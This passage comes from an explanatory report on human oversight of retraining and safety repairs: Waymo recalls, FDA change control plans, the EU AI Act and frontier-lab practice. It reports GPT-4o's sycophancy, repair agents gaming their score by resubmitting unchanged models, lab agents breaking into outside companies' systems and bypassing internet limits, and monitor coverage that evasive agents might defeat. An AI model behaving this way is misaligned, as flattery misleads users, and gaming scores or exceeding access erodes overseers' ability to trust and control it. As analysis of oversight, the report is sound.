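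Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day. The report it filed on 10 December treats the repair as complete and does not mention the new incident. The report links 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, but the district had recorded 20 violations, according to Community Impact (2025). The difference might come from violations that never led to a citation, or from a second fault that the update did not address.

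The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request would have been expensive to meet because it covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Keeping the cars off only the bus routes during those hours would have cost less. Atlanta's schools made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026).

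Waymo kept working on the problem and tested its software on the district's buses in December, but by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). At least four of them came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against the company, and the update may still have reduced violations. For example, if NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the two months before the update was complete and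 30 in the nine school months since, 60% would have come afterwards, even though the monthly number had fallen from 10 to just over 3. Comparing violations per stopped bus before and after the update would be much more informative.

Waymo could have treated the repair as provisional for longer. Suppose the fault made its cars pass one in every 5,000 stopped buses (an invented rate). The updated cars would have to encounter about 15,000 stopped buses without a violation before Waymo could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take five weeks. The district wanted the restriction to last until Waymo could ensure that its cars would obey the law, and such a test would have given both sides an agreed date for lifting it.

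### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident. On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a query to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one just behind the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

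Remote assistance hands over one decision on one trip. In this case the agent didn't steer, and her answer didn't improve the model, so the next uncertain car would have to request help again. The answer helps repair the model only if someone checks it, labels the recording and uses it in training. If Waymo's retraining loop had stored this "No" as correct, it would have trained the model to ignore flashing lights.

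Good remote assistance can also hide a fault. If agents answer correctly every time, the fleet commits no violations even though the model still can't recognise a bus. A company should therefore count requests for help as well as violations before it says the fault is fixed.

The incident also shows a weakness in how the car used the answer. The car had safely stopped, and a single reply was enough to make it move again. Waiting until the stop arms folded in would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that resembles a school bus, although some parked buses would then hold up traffic for longer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer.

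### Flooded roads and the limits of a restriction

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

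The car had detected the water, so the fault lay in how it responded. The restriction left that fault in place and relied on keeping cars away from floods, which works only if Waymo knows where the floods will be. Claims Journal (2026) reported that during a storm in Atlanta on 20 May, a Waymo drove onto a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flood alerts that the company monitors. A passenger in another car told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Waymo told the newspaper that the alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

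Waymo then went further and suspended its service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A suspension protects people even if the forecast is wrong about a particular street, but it also stops trips on thousands of dry streets, so a company can't keep it in place for long.

In its recall report, Waymo calls the restriction an interim remedy and says the final one is still in development. NHTSA asked the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report. Acknowledging that the case is unresolved is more honest than declaring it closed, but the fleet will depend on the restriction until someone finishes the final remedy.

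### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone case involved two rounds of restrictions. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

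Those measures were suited to announced closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Their software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. A better list of planned closures might have kept the cars away, but it would not have changed how they responded to the cones.

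The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. This condition was stricter because it required them to explain the fault as well as guard against it. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June.

The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The company began updating cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The weeks that followed presumably served as a trial, because Waymo did not announce the return of public freeway service, starting in Phoenix, until 30 July, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF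 Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

Later in 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that three of the company's cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to get around a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy, and kept its cars off freeways.

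It isn't clear whether this was the old fault or a new one with the same result. If the June software recognised the Burlingame zones and entered them anyway, engineers would need to look at how it weighs hazards. If it didn't recognise them, more examples of unusual closures might help. The difference hardly matters for the second of the three decisions, because a regulator can take cars off a road without knowing why they fail there. In this case, the regulator made that decision instead of the company.

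### Comparisons with human drivers, and the missing cases

Waymo responds to critics by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its chief safety officer told CBS News that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters each week and that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. He also praised the district for reportedly reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's violations.

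The totals are fair evidence that Waymo isn't the main danger to children at bus stops, but they can't show who is more likely to pass a given bus, because nearly all the traffic in Austin has a human driver. The Safety Board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them. A careless driver endangers the children on her own route, whereas Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the fault. Even if Waymo's cars are better than people on average, that doesn't show the November update worked.

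Waymo says its safety data, from more than 200 million miles without a driver, show that its cars are already making roads safer. It also says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is limited evidence that the repair worked, because somebody has to record and report a violation before a citation is issued, and schools were closed for part of that time. NHTSA is also investigating a separate case in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries.

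These cases are a poor guide to how often repairs fail, because they leave out failures that Waymo fixed without publicity. Suppose the company confirmed 200 faults in a year and repaired 190 at the first attempt. Few of those 190 would reach a regulator or a newspaper, but the ten failed repairs would have a good chance of being reported. Anyone who read only the public files would conclude that most repairs fail. Some failed repairs will be missing too. Cameras on Austin's buses and passengers' videos of frightening rides can capture a recurring fault, but one that returns on an empty road at night may leave no record outside the company.

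The files are more reliable on the order of events. In two of the three cases, Waymo declared a fault repaired and similar failures followed. In the third, a restriction failed within a month. To find out how unusual this is, a regulator could ask for a list of every fault the Field Safety Committee has accepted as real, with the date of each repair and any later recurrence.

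## Frontier AI laboratories: who starts, stops and approves training

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable language models, often lack a check like the school bus camera that can show a supposedly repaired car has failed again. The person who receives a harmful answer may be pleased with it, so the laboratories' staff have to decide what counts as a failure before they can tell whether a retrained model still has it. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the laboratories' own reports.

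### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

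OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

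OpenAI used both automatic and human checks before the release. It ran its usual tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

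OpenAI went with the favourable figures over a vague human objection, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The figures were weaker evidence than they looked, because the user trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them. Flattering users for approval would therefore improve a model's results in the trial. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, so their unease was less dependent on the training and deserved more weight.

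After the rollout finished on Friday, staff monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday they had confirmed that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could affect a great many of them.

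Afterwards OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Deception, invented facts and personality problems can now block a release, as other safety problems already could. The company also committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions, even when the user trial looks good. It planned to add a sycophancy test and an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

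The new rule does not specify how many testers have to object or who weighs their objections against the scores. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a few needless delays would have done little harm, and one or two uneasy experts should probably have been enough to delay a release. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, experts would barely have time to form an impression.

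### Agents that repair ten known faults

There are now public tests for sycophancy, and software can do much of the repair once a fault has a good test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain language models to reduce sycophancy and nine other faults, including deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

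The researchers chose widely studied faults that a deployed model might plausibly have. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the answer key was right and that the bad answers showed the fault itself rather than a misunderstanding of the question. They also avoided any model that scored almost zero on a test, because it might lack the ability to do the task. These checks are trigger confirmation and attribution, but people did them once for each kind of failure instead of once for each case.

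Four agents then surveyed the published research, and five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeated the same steps:

1. It read the survey and the results so far, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. It submitted its code to an automatic monitor, which rejected forbidden shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model.
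4. It trained a small language model for about 30 minutes.
5. It sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring and shared the result with the other agents.

None of these steps needed a person. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, which rewards balanced progress. With two tests, shares of 90% and 10% give √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while two shares of 50% give 50%. A method scores zero if it leaves any test unimproved.

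For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and those models improved too. In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended). The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

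The gate was less strict about regressions. It rejected a model only if the model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. The test for each had only 200 or 300 questions, so a fall of less than about 11 points could be put down to chance. Instruction following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chance is unlikely to explain all ten falls, and a person approving a release would have good reason to refuse a model that had become less sycophantic but noticeably worse at doing what users ask.

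The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to a monitor that read the records afterwards. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might do worse against agents that were.

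### The agents and 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' work in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The team turned each idea into code, trained the same small models with it and scored the results in the same way. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

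The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their results and try again, and their winning score was the best of roughly 150. The researchers each submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks for regressions, but the researchers would presumably have revised their ideas if they had seen those results.

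On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human proposal may therefore have lost mainly because it needed more attempts.

A second experiment is a better test of what human guidance adds. In 30 runs the agents started from one of the researchers' ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that paying an expert $150 an hour to propose a starting point is poor value when an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and can test its own ideas. It doesn't mean that the agents could have managed without human research, since all of them could read the published literature.

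The most important human work came earlier, when people chose the faults and checked the tests. OpenAI had not done this work in April 2025. If it had given a team of agents the tests it was using then, the agents would have had no reason to reduce the model's flattery and might have increased it to please the trial users.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Agents could make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, and a laboratory would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues restrict their claim to faults that existing tests can measure. They also concede that new or rare faults have no tests for agents to improve on, and that some faults may appear only when a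 model works on a task for days, which makes each repair attempt much slower.

### How much of the work people still do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explain the main levels, which Anthropic calls automation levels (AL).

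| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, limited help above it | Most or all of the work | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | About two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general instruction | Supervise | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | None |

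The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. Anthropic reports no AL5, which would be a closed loop, in any area it measured. But moving from AL3 to AL4 still changes a researcher's job from directing each step to judging a nearly finished result. In the experiments on automation bias, people in that position tended to accept wrong answers.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. Written records may also understate supervision, because a researcher who spends an hour reading an agent's results and changes nothing may leave no message.

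There is some reason for caution about such figures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. An index based on records avoids some of these problems, but the company is still assessing itself.

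OpenAI measured how often people intervened. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they had to do so in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because a task can count as AI-led even if its supervisor steps in. A company would also need to know how long the interventions took to plan its staffing, since each might be a one-line answer or an afternoon of debugging.

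Both companies graded themselves, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) relied on outside experts. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may judge work on their own questions harshly. But the same model had beaten the human proposals when fixed tests determined success, so the difference fits Bowkis and colleagues' warning about work that is hard to judge.

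### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic's report also shows that people review few of its agents' actions. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Raj, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person.

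People therefore see one flagged record in 2,000. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two records in every thousand, so people see roughly one in every one to two million records overall. That number of handovers is manageable, but people rely on software to choose the right 50.

Reading a random sample would help less here than in the warehouse. Reading 3,000 unflagged records at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. If people found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged records contained a problem. At Anthropic's volume, that could still leave 50,000 to 100,000 bad records a week. It would be more practical to test the software by planting records with known faults and counting how many reach the final 50.

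Human code review has become the bottleneck on Anthropic's speed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Decisions to stop training

In most of the loops described so far, a faulty model can do no harm until it is in use, so the release gate is the last protection that matters. The most capable models can now do harm earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. A perfect release gate would not have prevented this, because it happened before any release.

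OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

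In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the decision to an agent that bypassed limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the training run concerned, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only when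 it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

In all these cases the company itself decided to stop and would decide when to restart. The September condition is stricter than a fixed period, because two weeks can pass without anyone finding the cause. But it is weaker than the condition Waymo's safety committee set in May, which kept cars off freeways until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Confidence varies from person to person, and a company losing ground to competitors has a strong incentive to feel confident early. OpenAI could have made the condition easier to check by naming a test, such as a set number of training runs in a sealed environment with no attempt to get out.

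Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The whole model was an unresolved case, since staff had confirmed the fault but had not repaired it in time. OpenAI had released a model in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time test results supported the doubts, and such results are much harder to overrule than a tester's impression.

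In September OpenAI also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. During the summer, training continued until somebody found a reason to stop it, but under this proposal it would stop unless somebody could justify continuing. That suits failures that are rare but very harmful, because waiting to confirm each one is too risky. It would also create more work for the few people able to judge the argument, and the safety case will be of little use if they have to approve it overnight.

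### Outside checks on Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Two assessments that METR published in November 2026, based on extensive private data from Anthropic, show what outside evaluators can add.

Anthropic set itself a threshold as an early warning that AI is speeding up the company's research to a dangerous degree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A warning level is useful only if someone recognises that a model has reached it, and the company and an informed outsider could disagree about that after looking at much of the same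 evidence.

The second assessment estimates how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research. If the work of reviewing models grows in step with their capabilities, a review that used to keep pace with development would need about 30% more staff time at the low end of that range and three times as much at the high end.

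In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. This is much better than a company's unsupported assurance, but an outsider's disagreement doesn't stop a training run. Anthropic can listen to METR and still continue, just as OpenAI listened to its testers in April 2025 and still released the model.

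## Rules that fix human roles in advance

After something had gone wrong, Waymo and the AI laboratories decided whether to stop or release a system. A medical device manufacturer can make many of these decisions before its first retraining round, and a regulator can then hold the manufacturer to them.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A model in a retraining loop might therefore need a new application for every round. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative by allowing manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. Changes consistent with an authorised plan need no further application if the device remains safe and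 effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps these parts. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the reissue also covers when a change still requires a new application.

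The guidance is a recommendation, but an authorised plan is binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as unlawful to sell and may seize it or go to court.

The planned changes should be few, specific and testable, and they must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy and making the software work with another scanner can both qualify. The plan should specify how often updates will happen and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

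The protocol also lists the triggers for retraining. The FDA's examples are a certain amount of new data, an observed drift in the data, and a fixed interval. The FDA does not recommend that a person confirm each trigger, so protecting patients from a bad round of retraining depends on the tests before release.

People have a larger role in preparing the data. When clinicians decide the right answers, the FDA asks how many take part, what their qualifications are, what information they see and how the manufacturer combines their judgments. Developers must have no access to the test cases, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly, which is a particular risk in a system that retrains many times.

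### Setting the pass mark before retraining

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, stays within a set margin of the original model's.

Suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points, so a retrained model's true detection rate must be at least 88%. A retrained model that detects 89.5% of 400 test episodes fails, because with so few episodes its true rate could plausibly be as low as 86.5%. With the same result on 2,000 episodes, the lower limit is about 88.2% and the model passes.

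People have to label those episodes. If three clinicians each spend two minutes on every episode, labeling 2,000 episodes takes 200 hours of their combined time. A plan can therefore remove the wait for the FDA but leave most of the human work in a retraining round.

The FDA recommends comparing each new model with both the original and the latest version. If the manufacturer compared it only with the latest version, each update could lose almost two percentage points of sensitivity and still pass, so five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to about 80%.

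What the manufacturer does next depends on the result:

| Result | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| The change is in the plan, followed the protocol and met the criteria | Release it, document it and inform users |
| The model missed its criteria | Record the failure and do not release the change |
| The model failed, but for a reason unrelated to the plan | It may test again |
| The change is in the plan but did not follow the protocol | Most likely apply to the FDA again |
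| The change is not in the plan | Assess it under the ordinary rules, and apply again if it is significant |

The third row depends on someone deciding whether the model or the test was at fault, and the manufacturer has an interest in blaming the test. An inadequate model with a 5% chance of passing any one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. An independent person should therefore approve the explanation for the failure before anyone repeats the test.

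The last row can apply even when retraining improves the model. In the FDA's example, another round of retraining produces a model that can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to determine the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. It also needs a new application, even though the plan covers the change itself.

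### Updates without a person

A plan must state whether software will install the changes automatically, people will review or decide on them, or both. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. A plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

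The FDA's expectations are less clear when a language model does the checking, as in Keeta's customer-service loop. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance requires justified right answers and separate test data but sets no accuracy threshold for a language model acting as a judge. A 2026 FDA discussion paper asks how to evaluate a machine supervisor but does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs for an update selected by such a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. People would then again decide whether to release these updates, at least until someone has shown that the judge makes few serious mistakes.

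### How Fibresolve changed under its plan

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised a change plan along with the original device. The model is locked, meaning it does not learn while doctors are using it, but the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it and release a new version.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update made under the plan. The manufacturer first had to separate the data for retraining, tuning and final testing, with no patient in more than one group. Otherwise the model might have recognised patients from its training data, and the test would have overstated its accuracy on new ones.

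The retrained model then had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any subgroup of patients. The manufacturer could release the update only after the model passed both checks, but it did not need to submit a new application to the FDA.

The subgroup comparison is hard to do well for a rare disease. If a subgroup includes only 40 people with the disease and the model detects it in 85% of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Careful review at the release gate cannot reduce this uncertainty without more patients, so the FDA and the manufacturer have to agree in advance on how much they will accept for small groups.

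### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used this option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted how many of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) did.

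At most 43 of the devices authorised in those years have a plan for retraining, and the number is probably smaller because a plan may cover only other changes, such as compatibility with new equipment. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of plan. Retraining was also rare before these plans existed. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found only six devices that manufacturers had updated by retraining, although the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by 2022.

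The public documents often leave out part of the plan. About 83% of the 43 plans reported a protocol for making changes, and 72% reported all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users. A doctor may therefore know that a model can change but be unable to find out what tests the next version must pass.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out. A manufacturer can plan for a larger set of scans from known equipment, but it can't easily plan for a failure nobody has seen yet, which is often what a retraining loop is most needed to repair.

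Another reason may be that manufacturers are under little pressure to look for slow failures. *AEGIS* reports that more than 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock them. The FDA's adverse event database does not capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because manufacturers do not have to report it. Unlike a robotaxi that passes a school bus, a model that detects slightly fewer tumours each year may leave no video or date of the failure.

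This evidence shows what the FDA requires and how many manufacturers have accepted its terms, but not whether devices with plans are safer or improve faster than those without.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers many fields besides medicine. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. The warehouse's postcode reader would probably not count as high-risk.

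These duties do not apply yet. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment delayed the Act's accuracy requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

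**Article 14** requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

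The article covers the use of a system rather than its retraining. It can require that someone be able to overrule a model's diagnosis, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm a trigger or approve each retrained model.

**Article 15** applies more directly to retraining. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and the warehouse would create one if it trained the model on the model's own misreadings. The article lets the provider choose the remedy.

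**Article 43** requires the provider of a high-risk system to put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act is less specific about what the provider must write down. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. A plan to "retrain the model every quarter to improve accuracy" would allow almost any change, while a plan that named every data source could rule out a sensible repair. A medical device must also satisfy separate EU device law, under which the same retraining may count as a significant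 change. The proposed reform of that law would add change plans like the FDA's.

Even a detailed plan describes models that do not exist yet, and one successful retraining is weak evidence that the next will succeed. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests that providers declare an upper limit on the chance that a model falls short of its stated accuracy. Neither the EU nor the FDA explicitly requires this. Supporting such a limit would take a lot of evidence. Even if ten independent retraining runs all met the standard, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

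### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used in government decisions. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software. He also argues that the policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the software's mistakes to the people overseeing it.

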